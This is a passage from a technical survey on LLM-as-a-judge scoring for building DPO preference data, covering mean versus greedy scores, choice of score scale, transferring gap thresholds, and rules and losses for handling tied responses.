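Almost all of the mean's gain over the mode comes from breaking ties. GPT-4o's mode tied on 17% of pairs, and each tie counted as half correct. The mean was right on 72% of those pairs, 22 points better than the mode's 50%. Over 17% of pairs, that adds 3.7 points of accuracy, out of a total gain of 4.0. The same calculation for Llama gives 6.7 out of 7.1. On the pairs where the mode doesn't tie, the mean and the mode are about equally accurate.

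Asking for an explanation first reduces this benefit. For GPT-4o's pointwise scores on RewardBench, an explanation cut the typical spread of the distribution from about 10% of the scale to 4%. Writing the explanation largely determines the score, so the distribution then shows little uncertainty. When Wang, Zhang and Choi used the mean for pointwise or pairwise scores, judges did better without an explanation in 30 of 40 cases. With the mode, GPT-4o did slightly better with an explanation, at 85.1% against 84.0%.

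They tried only one style of explanation per format, and none of their judges was built to reason at length. Judges that reason before answering probably have very narrow score distributions by the time they give a score, so taking the mean may add little. Repeated runs could still help, because the judge reasons afresh each time and may reach a different score.

*Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* found similar gains from the mean with two judges but a serious failure with a third. Across ten sets of preference pairs, Llama 3.3 70B picked the preferred response 80% of the time with the mean and 76% with an ordinary score from 1 to 10, with ties broken at random. For Phi-4 the figures were 80% and 74%, but Qwen3 14B did worse with the mean, at 64% compared with 74%. When the judges scored 22 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, Qwen3's means had a correlation of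 −0.15 with a reference ranking by GPT-5-Mini, while its ordinary scores had a correlation of 0.40.

The researchers attributed this to poorly calibrated probabilities. Their formula may also have contributed, because it doesn't rescale the probabilities to add up to 1. If a judge puts 40% of its probability on starting a sentence instead of writing a number, its score shrinks by 40%, whatever the quality of the response. A developer can check for this by adding up the probabilities of the allowed scores before using the mean. The researchers also trained a small classifier on the judge's internal activations, which raised Qwen3 to 78% but required training data.

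*TrustJudge* tests a judge's consistency rather than its accuracy. It counts how often the judge's scores disagree with its direct comparisons, for example when it scores one response higher but prefers the other. Its method asks the judge for a score out of 100, takes the mean and converts it back to the original scale. This reduced disagreements from 23.3% to 14.9% with Llama-3.1-70B as the judge and from 28.0% to 22.6% with GPT-4o.

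Part of that fall comes from how disagreement is defined. Two responses with equal scores count as a disagreement whenever the judge prefers one of them in the comparison, and mean scores are seldom equal. A judge can also agree with itself and still be wrong. But the results do show that small differences between means carry some information, since breaking ties at random would match the comparison only about half the time.

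### Why the cruder reading may train the better policy

All of these tests compare the judge's preferences with some reference. He and colleagues instead compared trained policies and got the opposite result. Using the Single-Basic prompt, they built one dataset from greedy scores, one from means and one from five-run averages. The policy trained on greedy scores beat the one trained on means by 1.4 points and the one trained on five-run averages by 1.9.

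They suggest that greedy decoding avoids noise from random sampling and from the way models split text into tokens. Sampling noise could explain the poor result for the five-run average, but not for the mean, which involves no sampling. Token splitting shouldn't matter much either, because every score from 0 to 9 is a single digit. The judge's probabilities also seem unlikely to have been useless, as Qwen3's were, because the judge was Llama-3.1-70B, whose means worked well in *TrustJudge*, and the closely related Llama 3.3 70B did well in the latent-information study.

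A likelier explanation is that the two kinds of test treat ties differently. An accuracy test gives half a point for a tie, so guessing on close pairs and being right 70% of the time raises the score. In DPO, a tied pair normally stays out of the dataset. Using the mean breaks the tie, so the pair enters the dataset with about a 30% chance that its label is reversed.

The accuracy of the labels can be roughly estimated from the RewardBench figures above. If a developer kept only the pairs whose two responses got different greedy scores from GPT-4o, about 91% of the labels would be right, compared with 88% if the developer used the mean to label every pair. For Llama-3.1-8B the figures are 84% and 79%. So the mean can agree better with people over all pairs and still produce a training set of the same size with more wrong labels.

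The effect could be larger in *AIR*, where gaps of 0 and 1 were the most common and pairs with a gap of 1 trained worse policies than pairs with a gap of 2 or 3. However, *AIR* doesn't explain how pairs were drawn from fractional scores. If those pairs also needed a gap of at least 1, most near-ties would have been excluded and this explanation would fail.

The DPO experiment in *TrustJudge* favours the mean. The researchers trained two models on preference pairs from 5,000 questions, using either whole-number scores from 1 to 5 or means on a 100-point scale. They tested the policies on AlpacaEval 2, which reports a plain win rate and one adjusted for the length of the answers:

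| Policy | Labels | Win rate | Length-adjusted win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Whole numbers, 1 to 5 | 20.93% | 19.13% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Means, 100-point scale | 24.16% | 20.52% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Whole numbers, 1 to 5 | 15.09% | 16.82% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Means, 100-point scale | 18.76% | 18.54% |

The gains shrink by more than half for Llama and by about half for Qwen when the test adjusts for length. With 805 questions, each win rate is uncertain by about 1.5 points. The experiment changed both the scale and how the score was read, so it can't show which change helped.

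Both results could be right. On a 5-point scale, several responses to a question will often share the top score, so the developer has to pick the chosen response arbitrarily. The developer can use the mean to find the best of them. If that response is then paired with the worst one, the gap is still wide, so no near-ties enter the data. The mean would do harm only if the developer also kept close pairs.

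An experiment could settle this by changing only how the score is read, with the same judge, scale and responses. One dataset would contain only pairs whose greedy scores differ by at least 2 points, labelled once by greedy score and once by mean score. Another of the same size would include pairs with tied greedy scores, labelled by the mean. If near-ties are the problem, both sets of labels should produce equally good policies on the first dataset, and mean labels should produce a worse policy only on the second. If greedy scores produce better policies on both, near-ties are not the cause.

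A 1.4-point difference is not large in this kind of experiment, so each policy would need several training runs. In *AIR*, Pair-Explained led Pair-Guided-Explained by 0.9 points with the Qwen judge and trailed it by 1.2 with the UltraFeedback questions.

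## Which numeric scale should the judge use?

Developers ask judges to score responses from 1 to 5, 1 to 10 or 0 to 100, or sometimes only to say whether a response is acceptable. Plain DPO uses only the order of the scores, so the scale can affect the policy only by changing which responses tie and which pairs pass the filter.

In the sky example, B and C both scored 7 out of 10. On a 0 to 100 scale, the judge might have given them 74 and 68, turning the tie into a usable pair. If it could only accept or reject, it might have accepted A, B and C, and every usable pair would then have D as the rejected response. But a finer scale can't help if the judge doesn't distinguish between B and C, or gives both a default score of 70. The extra precision is also only noise if B would score 67 instead of 74 on another run.

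### How much of the scale a judge uses

*The Format is the Filter* (Gondara, Novikova and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a finer scale adds in practice. The researchers took 15,406 responses to 4,000 *UltraFeedback* prompts and had three judges score all of them in five formats. In three formats, the judge saw one response at a time and either accepted or rejected it, rated it from 1 to 5, or scored it from 0 to 100. The judge prompts for these three formats differed only in their last line. In the other two, the judge compared each response with either one fixed response to the same prompt or every other response to that prompt. The researchers used greedy decoding and turned reasoning off.

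The judges left most of the numbers on the 0 to 100 scale unused. DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave only 37 of the 101 possible scores, and 99.6% of its scores were multiples of five. Qwen3.5-9B and Nemotron-3-Nano-30B each gave 33 different scores, and 95.9% and 74.7% of their scores, respectively, were multiples of five.

Even a count of 37 flatters the judge, because a score it gave twice counts as much as one it gave 3,791 times. A better measure starts from the tie probability, the chance that two responses drawn at random get the same score. If $f_k$ is the share of responses that received score $k$, then

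$$T = \sum_k f_k^2, \qquad D = \frac{1}{T}$$

Here $T$ is the tie probability and $D$ is the effective number of levels. If a judge uses ten scores equally often, $T$ is 10 × 0.1², or 0.1, and $D$ is 10. If it gives one of the ten scores to 70% of responses and divides the rest equally among the other nine, $T$ rises to 0.5 and $D$ falls to 2.

The two random responses usually answer different prompts, so $T$ doesn't measure how often a developer will see ties when building pairs. The table therefore also gives the share of prompts on which two or more responses tied for the top score. Each range covers the three judges.

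| Format | Tie probability | Effective number of levels | Prompts with a tie at the top | Top response was also GPT-4's favourite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept or reject | 50–58% | 1.7–2.0 | 77–78% | 48–51% |
| 1 to 5 | 24–30% | 3.3–4.2 | 60–66% | 48–58% |
| 0 to 100 | 10–14% | 7.0–9.9 | 40–47% | 54–62% |

The 0 to 100 scale offers twenty times as many scores as the 1 to 5 scale, but it was equivalent to only about 7 to 10 equally used levels, two to three times as many as the 1 to 5 scale. DeepSeek gave 70% of responses a score of 85, 75, 65 or 45, and those four scores account for at least 85% of its ties.

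It is less clear why judges repeat themselves like this. Sato, Kim and colleagues, who study judges of machine translation, link it to instruction tuning and reinforcement learning, which are known to make a model's output less varied.

Gondara and colleagues did not test a 1 to 10 scale, which can have at most 10 effective levels. Their judges used between 66% and 83% of the capacity of the 1 to 5 scale. If they used the same share of a 1 to 10 scale, it would have 7 or 8 effective levels, about as many as the 0 to 100 scale. This is a guess, since judges tend to use a smaller share of longer scales.

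The effective number of levels measures how widely a judge spreads its scores, not whether the scores are right. A judge that picked whole numbers from 0 to 100 at random would have 101 levels. Nemotron had more levels than DeepSeek on this scale (8.2 against 7.0), but its top response was GPT-4's favourite on only 54% of prompts, against 61% for DeepSeek. The format that compared every response with every other had the most levels, between 14 and 28, but did worse than the 0 to 100 scale with all three judges. Its design was at least partly to blame, because each comparison showed the responses in the order they were listed and the judges favoured certain positions.

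For a given judge, though, switching from a 1–5 scale to a 0–100 scale raised agreement with GPT-4's preferred response by 3 to 5 points. Some of the extra distinctions therefore carried information about quality, at least when measured against GPT-4's preferences. The researchers had no human ratings for comparison.

Kendall's tau-b, a common measure of how well two rankings agree, hides this gain because it adjusts for ties. By that measure, accept-or-reject was the best of the five formats for two of the three judges. Gondara and colleagues give an example in which the reference ranks three responses a, b, c and the judge accepts a and b but rejects c. Tau-b is about 0.82, which looks strong, but a developer who wants the best response still has to choose between a and b at random. Tau-a, which does not adjust for ties, is 0.67. Researchers who recommend a coarse scale because of its tau-b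 may be overlooking its ties.

### Whether the format changed the trained models

The researchers then used DeepSeek's scores to select training data. For each prompt they kept the response with the highest score, breaking ties at random, and from these they kept the top 10%, 25% or 50%. They made similar selections at random and by length. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a small open model, three times on each selection, with different random seeds. They also trained three models on all the responses, for a total of 66 models.

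Each model answered 300 new prompts, and four other judges compared its answers with the response that GPT-4 had rated highest. At the 50% level, models trained on data selected with the 1 to 5 scale had win rates 5 to 11 points higher than those trained on randomly selected data, depending on the evaluating judge. The advantage was 4 to 9 points for the 0 to 100 scale and 3 to 9 points for accept-or-reject.

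No difference between formats held up under more than one of the four evaluating judges. Depending on the judge, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 3 to 5 points, and its confidence intervals rule out differences larger than 6 to 11 points. The experiment could easily have missed a 2-point advantage, about the size of many effects in this field.

Accept-or-reject scoring may be worse. The accept-or-reject models trailed the 1 to 5 models in all 12 comparisons (four evaluating judges and three selection sizes) and the 0 to 100 models in 11 of 12. These comparisons aren't independent, though, because all four judges evaluated the same models.

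The formats picked mostly different data. At the 50% level, an average of only 15% of the examples that appeared in at least one of two selections appeared in both, compared with about 7% for two random selections made in the same way. Gondara and colleagues suggest that many different selections from this pool are good enough to beat a random one. If so, the scoring format may matter more in a pool where good responses are scarce.

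All of this concerns supervised fine-tuning, so applying it to preference pairs is an inference. A tie for the top score should do less harm in preference pairs, since either of the tied responses can be the chosen one against a clearly worse response. The harm would instead be the loss of closer pairs, which a coarse scale turns into ties and so removes from the data. *TrustJudge* did train with DPO, but it did not isolate the effect of the scale.

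The result also depends on greedy decoding, since using a mean score instead makes even a 1 to 5 scale nearly continuous. For a judge that reports whole numbers, the evidence gives some reason to avoid an accept-or-reject scale but little reason to prefer 0 to 100 over 1 to 5.

### The same responses on thirteen ranges

A judge might also grade differently when the range changes, quite apart from how many levels it uses. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, had GPT-5-mini answer the questions in six benchmarks and then score its own answers on thirteen ranges. Some were ordinary, such as 0 to 5 and 0 to 100, and others were deliberately odd, such as −5 to 2. The rest of the prompt stayed the same. To compare the scores, they converted each one to a position between 0 and 100 within its range:

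$$s_{\text{norm}} = 100 \times \frac{s - s_{\min}}{s_{\max} - s_{\min}}$$

The choice of range affects the judge's scores even after conversion. The table shows seven of the ranges, with average scores on a mathematics benchmark (MATH-500) and a chat benchmark (Arena-Hard). The last column gives the share of answers across all six benchmarks whose converted score differed by more than 10 points from the one obtained with the 0 to 5 scale.

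| Range | MATH-500 | Arena-Hard | Answers that moved by more than 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 86.5 | 97.4 | – |
| 0 to 10 | 86.8 | 93.3 | 9.6% |
| 0 to 100 | 87.8 | 93.3 | 10.7% |
| 0 to 1 | 85.7 | 94.9 | 15.6% |
| 3 to 15 | 85.8 | 94.3 | 15.7% |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 85.2 | 88.3 | 19.4% |
| 0.74 to 1.48 | 85.4 | 89.9 | 24.0% |

Across the twelve alternatives to the 0 to 5 scale, 14.2% of scores moved by more than 10 points and 5.7% by more than 20, after conversion to a 100-point scale. Some of this movement comes from rounding and from variation between runs of the same judge. Whole-number scores on a 0 to 5 scale are 20 points apart after conversion, so rounding alone can move a score by up to 10 points.

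Scores shifted most on ranges whose top is an unfamiliar number. On a scale from 6.2 to 7.2, the judge scored 58.5% of the answers 7.0, which converts to 80 out of 100. On the 0 to 5 scale, it had given 78.9% of them full marks. Telling it to use 7.2 for a perfect answer mostly fixed this on MATH-500, where the share of scores that differed from the 0 to 5 result by more than 10 points fell from 65% to 3%. On Arena-Hard, that share fell only from 97% to 72%. A scale from 6.2 to 7.2 is unlikely to be used for labelling preference data, but the judge's tendency to choose familiar numbers seems to be the same one that makes most scores out of 100 multiples of five.

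Scores were more sensitive on open-ended tasks. After adding WildBench and WritingBench, two benchmarks of real user requests and writing tasks, Kim and colleagues found that 19.9% of scores moved by more than 10 points on tasks that call for judgment, against 11.8% on tasks with checkable answers. The judgment group includes IFEval, which has the highest rate at 26.0%, even though a program can check whether an answer follows its instructions. Without IFEval, the group's average is 17.9%. Arena-Hard, at 9.9%, was steadier than three of the four benchmarks with checkable answers. The difference therefore comes mainly from WildBench and WritingBench, but their tasks resemble the prompts in preference datasets more than mathematics problems do.

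The effect of changing the scale also varied with the language of the judge's instructions. On IFEval, switching from a 0–5 scale to a 0–10 scale moved 20% of scores by more than 10 points when the instructions were in English, and 28% when they were in Korean or Japanese.

Because 78.9% of answers got full marks, the tie probability was at least 62%, and the 0 to 5 scale had at most 1.6 effective levels in this experiment. In *The Format is the Filter*, a 1 to 5 scale had 3.3 to 4.2. The difference is probably because one strong model wrote all the answers here (and graded its own work), while the *UltraFeedback* responses came from models of very unequal ability. A developer therefore has to measure a scale's effective number of levels on responses from the policy in question.

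A ranking of models would not show any of this. When GPT-5-mini scored eight models on MATH-500 and Arena-Hard, their order was the same on all six scoring ranges tested. Averaging over hundreds of answers hides changes in individual scores, but a preference pair depends on only two scores.

### Agreement with people on a 0 to 5 scale

One study, *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026, *npj Artificial Intelligence*), does recommend a particular scale. Twelve graduate students and six judges rated 150 items, 25 from each of six benchmarks, on scales of 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. The researchers compared the average human and judge scores for each item using the intraclass correlation, which reaches 1 when the two always match.

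| Items | 0 to 5 | 0 to 10 | 0 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six benchmarks | 0.853 | 0.805 | 0.840 |
| MT-Bench (chat answers) | 0.517 | 0.570 | 0.470 |
| SummEval (summaries) | 0.582 | 0.463 | 0.567 |
| STS-B (similarity of two sentences) | 0.905 | 0.878 | 0.928 |

Human and judge scores agreed most on the 0 to 5 scale overall, but not by much. The average distance between them was 11.1% of the range on 0 to 5, 11.5% on 0 to 100 and 12.2% on 0 to 10. On MT-Bench, the benchmark closest to ordinary preference data, agreement was highest on 0 to 10, but this result is based on only 25 items and could easily be chance.

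The study also doesn't compare coarse scales with fine ones, because people and judges could give fractional scores on all three, such as 3.7 on the 0 to 5 scale. The scales differed in the size of their numbers, so the results don't show whether five whole-number levels are enough.

The intraclass correlation is also stricter than preference pairs require. Suppose people gave the four answers in the sky example 8, 6, 6 and 3, where the judge gave 9, 7, 7 and 4. The judge is a point too generous every time, which lowers the correlation, but the order and the gaps are the same, and a gap threshold would select the same pairs. (A score floor might not.)

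The agreement between each judge's scores on the three scales is more useful for building pairs. The correlation averaged 0.95 on toxicity ratings, but on MT-Bench it averaged 0.74 and fell as low as 0.48 for Mistral-7B, the smallest judge. Li and colleagues sampled the scores with some randomness, so the change of scale didn't cause all of the disagreement. Still, the difference between kinds of task fits the results with GPT-5-mini.

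### Carrying a threshold to another scale

It is tempting to convert a threshold by doubling it, so that a gap of 2 on a 1 to 5 scale becomes a gap of 4 on a 1 to 10 scale. The arithmetic is already slightly off. A 1 to 5 scale spans 4 points and a 1 to 10 scale spans 9, so a score $s$ on the shorter scale corresponds to

$$s' = 1 + \tfrac{9}{4}(s-1)$$

on the longer one, and a gap of 2 becomes 4.5. With whole-number scores the developer has to choose between 4 and 5.

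Rounding causes a bigger problem. Imagine that the judge has an exact opinion of each response and rounds it to the nearest whole number on whichever scale it has to use:

| Exact opinions, on 1 to 5 | Scores on 1 to 5 | Gap | Scores on 1 to 10 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.6 and 3.4 | 5 and 3 | 2 | 9 and 6 | 3 |
| 4.4 and 2.6 | 4 and 3 | 1 | 9 and 5 | 4 |
| 4.4 and 1.6 | 4 and 2 | 2 | 9 and 2 | 7 |

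A threshold of 2 on the shorter scale keeps the pairs in the top and bottom rows, whereas a threshold of 4 on the longer scale drops the top row and keeps the middle one. A gap of 2 on the shorter scale can correspond to any gap from 2 to 7 on the longer one, so no conversion factor will select the same pairs on both scales.

Real judges don't round this neatly. On Arena-Hard, GPT-5-mini's average score, converted to a scale of 0 to 100, fell from 97.4 when it used the 0 to 5 scale to 93.3 when it used 0 to 10. That drop is equivalent to taking one point out of ten from about 40% of the answers. When a judge lowers the scores of its best answers more than those of its worst, the gaps between them shrink, even after the scores are converted.

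### Carrying a threshold to another judge

A threshold can fail just as badly when the judge changes but the scale doesn't. Kim and colleagues had 17 judges score GPT-5-mini's answers to science and mathematics questions with known solutions. For five of these judges, the table shows how often a correct answer scored higher than an incorrect one (with a tie counting half) and the gap between the average scores of correct and incorrect answers.

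| Judge | Correct answer scored higher | Average lead, as a share of the range | Average lead in points, on 0 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 93% | 83% | 4.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 93% | 75% | 3.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 90% | 45% | 2.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 89% | 24% | 1.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70% | 11% | 0.6 |

Llama-3.1-70B distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones almost as reliably as GPT-4o-mini, but with a score gap about half as large, so a small gap from one judge can be as trustworthy as a large gap from another.

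LLM-jp-4's minimum score gap of 2, set for GPT-OSS-120B, is 22% of the range, or about a quarter of the lead this judge typically gives a correct answer over a wrong one. Llama-3.1-70B's average lead is only slightly more than 22% of the range, so the same rule would probably discard many pairs in which one answer is right and the other wrong. The comparison is rough because the leads come from a 0 to 5 scale and from answers to different questions.

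After changing the scale or the judge, a developer can reset the threshold by scoring the same sample of responses under both the old and new setups. The simplest method is to pick the new threshold that keeps about the same share of pairs. The dataset then stays about the same size, but the quality of its labels can still change, because a weaker judge will mislabel more of those pairs. If the sample includes pairs with a known better response, the developer can instead choose the smallest gap at which the new judge's labels are as accurate as the old one's.

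The score floor needs the same treatment. LLM-jp-4's minimum of 7 out of 10 converts to 3.67 on a 1 to 5 scale, so with whole-number scores the minimum has to be either 3 or 4. It also makes sense to run the check separately for each kind of prompt, because a threshold that keeps the right share of pairs overall may still remove most of the mathematics prompts and hardly any of the writing ones. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) recommends the same separation for reports on judges in general.

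## What should happen when two responses tie?

In the sky example, B and C both score 7, between A's 9 and D's 4. This tie doesn't matter if the developer pairs the best response with the worst, because that pair is A and D. A developer who uses every pair loses one of the six, the pair of B and C. Ties affect best-against-worst selection only when they are at the top or bottom of the list. If A and B had both scored 9, the developer would need something other than the score to decide which became the chosen response. If all four had scored 7, the scores would give no basis for a pair.

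### How often responses share the top score

In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) measured both kinds of tie on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. Each prompt had four responses, three from the same 70-billion-parameter Llama model (one of them under different instructions) and one from a larger Llama model, so the responses were often close in quality. GPT-5 scored each response separately on a scale from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 distinct scores.

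GPT-5 gave two responses to the same prompt the same score 67% of the time, whereas the reference scores supplied with the data tied 16% of the time. A third of GPT-5's pairs did not tie, so it must often have marked a response down, but on 99% of prompts at least two responses shared its top score.

The 99% rate is more than twice what Gondara and colleagues found with the more varied responses in *UltraFeedback*. GPT-5's scores depended more on the prompt than on the response, and differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the variance.

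Landesberg measured how well the scores identify the single best response. With ties broken at random, choosing by score achieved 21% of the improvement that a perfect choice would bring over a random one. As noted above, ties at the top do less harm in preference pairs than in choosing a single best response.

### Rules for the two 7s

Suppose the developer uses all pairs and must decide how to handle B and C. B comes first in the list and is shorter.

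| Rule | Result for B and C | Likely effect on the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Discard | No pair | None |
| Draw at random | B over C or C over B | No added preference, on average |
| Take the first listed | B over C | Depends on what the order reflects |
| Prefer the shorter | B over C | Shorter answers |
| Prefer the longer | C over B | Longer answers |
| Ask the judge to compare them | The winner it names, if any | The judge's finer preferences, with more errors |
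| Keep the tie as a label | B and C marked equal | No added preference |

The usual practice is to discard tied pairs. Chen and colleagues cite the Llama 3 team, which dropped pairs with similar responses before DPO, but object that discarding these pairs wastes judgments that were expensive to collect.

LLM-jp-4 uses random selection only to break ties for the highest and lowest scores. Liu and colleagues pick one chosen response from those with the highest score and up to two rejected responses from those with the lowest, using a fixed random seed so that others can repeat the draw. If C had scored 4 like D, A could be paired with both, and the prompt would supply two training examples instead of one. The minimum gap still applies, so two tied responses never form a pair.

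Choosing the first response listed is often unintentional, because standard functions for finding a maximum return the first of any tied values. If all four responses score 7, the maximum and minimum functions return the same response. Without a gap threshold, that response is paired with itself, and the pair provides no training signal for DPO.

The order is harmless if it is arbitrary, but it may not be. Kim (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition*, had a model convert pictures of tables into HTML and then revise each result seven times using a judge's comments. The judge's scores, from 0 to 100, then decided which of the eight versions to keep. On 476 tables from financial reports, the top score was shared 90% of the time. Kim measured each version's similarity to the correct table on a scale from 0 to 1:

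| Version kept | Average change from the first version |
|---|---|
| Earliest with the top score | −0.006 |
| Random choice among those with the top score | −0.014 |
| Latest with the top score | −0.018 |
| Random choice among all eight, ignoring scores | −0.014 |

Taking the earliest version did better than the other tie rules because revision tended to make these tables worse, not because of the judge's scores. On a second set of 272 tables, where revision did no harm on average, the three rules gave similar results.

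Kim also ran a test in which the model produced eight versions of each table independently, so their order meant nothing. None of the three tie rules differed detectably from a random choice among all eight. But the test had only 40 tables, and its margins of error, between 0.01 and 0.02, are about as large as the biggest difference between the rules in the main experiment. It also compared each rule with random choice, not with the other rules. The result weakly supports the expectation that listing order doesn't matter when one policy samples all the responses, but the test involved choosing outputs, not training on them.

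### What a random label does to the loss

Suppose the developer pairs B with C and tosses a coin for the label. Let $m$ be the policy's implicit margin for B over C. The DPO loss is $-\log\sigma(m)$ if the coin favours B and $-\log\sigma(-m)$ if it favours C, so the expected loss is

$$L(m) = -\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\log\sigma(m) + \log\sigma(-m)\big], \qquad L'(m) = \sigma(m) - \tfrac{1}{2}$$

The slope $L'(m)$ is negative when $m$ is below zero and positive when it is above, so the loss is lowest at $m = 0$. The loss is 0.69 at $m = 0$, 1.13 at $m = \pm 2$ and 2.02 at $m = \pm 4$. Random labels therefore pull the policy back towards the reference model's preference between B and C.

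This holds only on average. In a real dataset the coin is flipped once per pair, and if it favours B, the loss on that pair keeps falling as $m$ grows. A policy that passes over the data several times may memorise the label. The developer can avoid this by including the pair twice, once with each response preferred. This gives the expected loss exactly, except that the pair counts twice.

Counting the tie as half a win for each response has the same effect. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (2024) treats ties this way when training reward models. In experiments with 32,768 training examples and varying shares of ties, the training curves were smoother with tied pairs than without them.

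A label that is better than a coin toss pulls the margin towards a value above zero. If the label favours B with probability $\gamma$, the expected loss is lowest at

$$m^* = \log\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}$$

This is 0 for a coin toss and about 1.3 for a label that favours B 78.5% of the time.

### Breaking ties by length

If the longer response always wins a tie, the labels no longer cancel out. The loss on every tied pair is then $-\log\sigma(m)$, where $m$ is the margin for the longer response over the shorter one, and this loss has no minimum at any finite $m$. Length is the only difference between the responses that always predicts the winner, so the policy learns to write longer answers.

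Landesberg similarly recalibrated five judges' scores with response length as an extra input, which broke many of the ties. On average, the new scores captured 2.6 percentage points more of the possible improvement. But among pairs with different scores, the share in the right order fell by 3.7 points.

Breaking ties in favour of the shorter response also teaches a feature, brevity, but a developer may want that because judges tend to favour long answers. Suppose the longer response wins 60% of the pairs that the judge can separate. If one pair in six is a tie and the shorter response wins every tie, the longer response wins half of all pairs.

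*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) uses such a rule. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model writes seven responses to each prompt and judges them itself on a 5-point scale. Single scores often tied, so the researchers averaged 11 judgments per response. They then treated close averages as ties. The chosen response is the shortest one in the top tier and the rejected response is the longest one in the bottom tier:

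$$\text{top tier: } s \ge S_{\max} - \rho\,(S_{\max}-S_{\min}), \qquad \text{bottom tier: } s \le S_{\min} + \rho\,(S_{\max}-S_{\min})$$

Here $s$ is a response's score, $S_{\max}$ and $S_{\min}$ are the highest and lowest scores for the prompt, and $\rho$ sets the width of the tiers. In the sky example, the scores span 5 points. With $\rho = 0.3$, the top tier starts at 7.5 and contains only A. With $\rho = 0.4$, it starts at 7 and also includes B and C, and the shortest of the three becomes the chosen response. If B is the shortest, it is chosen over A, even though B scored 7 and A scored 9.

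The researchers tested several values of $\rho$ on a simpler version of their method, in the last of four training rounds. The run in each row below starts from the same model, and the win rates are from AlpacaEval 2.

| $\rho$ | Win rate | Length-adjusted win rate | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no length control) | 36.11% | 34.68% | 2,063 |
| 0.1 | 35.37% | 35.49% | 2,005 |
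| 0.3 | 31.95% | 35.83% | 1,806 |

Raising $\rho$ from 0 to 0.3 made the answers an eighth shorter and lowered the plain win rate by 4 points. The length-adjusted win rate rose by about a point, which could be chance, so there is little sign that the rule changed the quality of the answers. A cruder filter on responses over 2,500 characters gave lower win rates on both measures than no length control.

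### Asking the judge again

A judge that gives two responses the same score may still be able to say which is better. Landesberg tested this on 7,000 pairs by showing GPT-5 both responses and letting it answer A, B or tie. Ties fell from 59.8% of pairs to 3.9%, and the share of the possible improvement captured rose from 21.1% to 61.2%. (The test included 500 easy pairs with a deliberately unhelpful response, which raised both figures.)

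GPT-5's separate scores tied on 3,662 pairs whose reference scores differed. GPT-5 named a winner in 97.9% of these pairs and was right 78.5% of the time. Its accuracy rose from 66% on pairs with close reference scores to 94% on pairs with scores far apart. These labels are much better than random guesses, but about one in five is wrong, so they are still noisy for DPO.

Pairwise comparison failed in Kim's experiment, where the judge had to name a winner. When the two versions differed, it chose the more accurate table only 48% of the time on one dataset and 49% on the other. It also changed its verdict in 24% and 30% of those comparisons when Kim reversed the order. Asking again doesn't help if the judge can't tell which version is better.

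Position can also influence a judge more when the scores are equal. In *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*, the model compares pairs of its own written judgments. After one round of training, it favoured the judgment shown first 88% of the time when the two gave the same score, and 56% of the time when they gave different scores. A developer who uses pairwise comparison to break ties should therefore run the comparison in both orders and discard the pair if the results differ.

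It is also safer to use the comparison only for ties. In small tests with four responses per prompt, Landesberg found that comparing every pair of responses led to worse selections than scoring each response separately, and used at least about twice as many tokens. With GPT-4.1-mini on 100 prompts, comparing pairs captured 12% of the improvement, while separate scoring captured 26%. With GPT-5 on 40 prompts, the shares were 69% and 80%.

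Scoring each response several times also breaks ties, but it helped less. On 500 prompts, averaging five GPT-5 scores cut ties for first place from 99% to 29%, but GPT-5 picked the best response only 51.4% of the time, up from 48.4%. Landesberg estimated that rescoring only the top two responses, and only when their scores were close, would pick the best response 51.0% of the time with 7.7 calls per prompt instead of 20.

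### Keeping the tie as a label

Chen and colleagues tested what happens when tied pairs stay in the data. For translation, they had a 7-billion-parameter model translate each sentence 32 times and scored the results with BLEURT, an automatic measure of similarity to a reference translation. They used the best and worst translations as a clear pair and the two with the closest scores as a tied pair. In the tied pair, they labelled the slightly higher-scoring translation the winner.

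Adding the tied pairs to plain DPO lowered output quality and kept the policy closer to the reference model in both translation and summarisation. The loss calculation predicts this if the labels on tied pairs are close to random.

The researchers then changed the loss so that a tie is a possible outcome. One version uses a model that the statisticians Rao and Kupper proposed in 1967, in which a rater names a winner only if the difference is large enough to notice:

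$$P(\text{B wins}) = \sigma(m-\alpha), \qquad P(\text{tie}) = (e^{2\alpha}-1)\,\sigma(m-\alpha)\,\sigma(-m-\alpha)$$

The threshold $\alpha$ sets how common ties are. Chen and colleagues chose $\alpha = \log 3$, about 1.1, so that two equally good responses tie half the time and each wins a quarter of the time. For a pair labelled as a tie, the loss is $-\log P(\text{tie})$. As with random labels, the loss is lowest at $m = 0$, but no individual label pushes the policy towards B or C. The other version, based on a model by Davidson, works similarly.

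The table gives the average implicit margins on translation pairs that the researchers kept out of training, with standard deviations, at $\beta = 0.1$.

| Training | Margin on clear pairs | Margin on tied pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO, clear pairs only | 8.2 ± 12.0 | 0.7 ± 13.2 |
| Plain DPO, clear and tied pairs | 2.4 ± 3.3 | 0.4 ± 4.8 |
| Rao-Kupper version, clear and tied pairs | 2.9 ± 4.3 | 0.0 ± 1.3 |
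| Davidson version, clear and tied pairs | 4.6 ± 5.8 | 0.0 ± 2.0 |

The first row shows a side effect of discarding ties. The average margin on tied pairs is close to zero, but the spread is very large, so the policy strongly favoured one of two nearly equal translations, but not consistently the better one. With either tie-aware loss, individual margins on tied pairs stayed close to zero. These policies performed about as well as plain DPO trained on clear pairs alone and stayed closer to the reference model.

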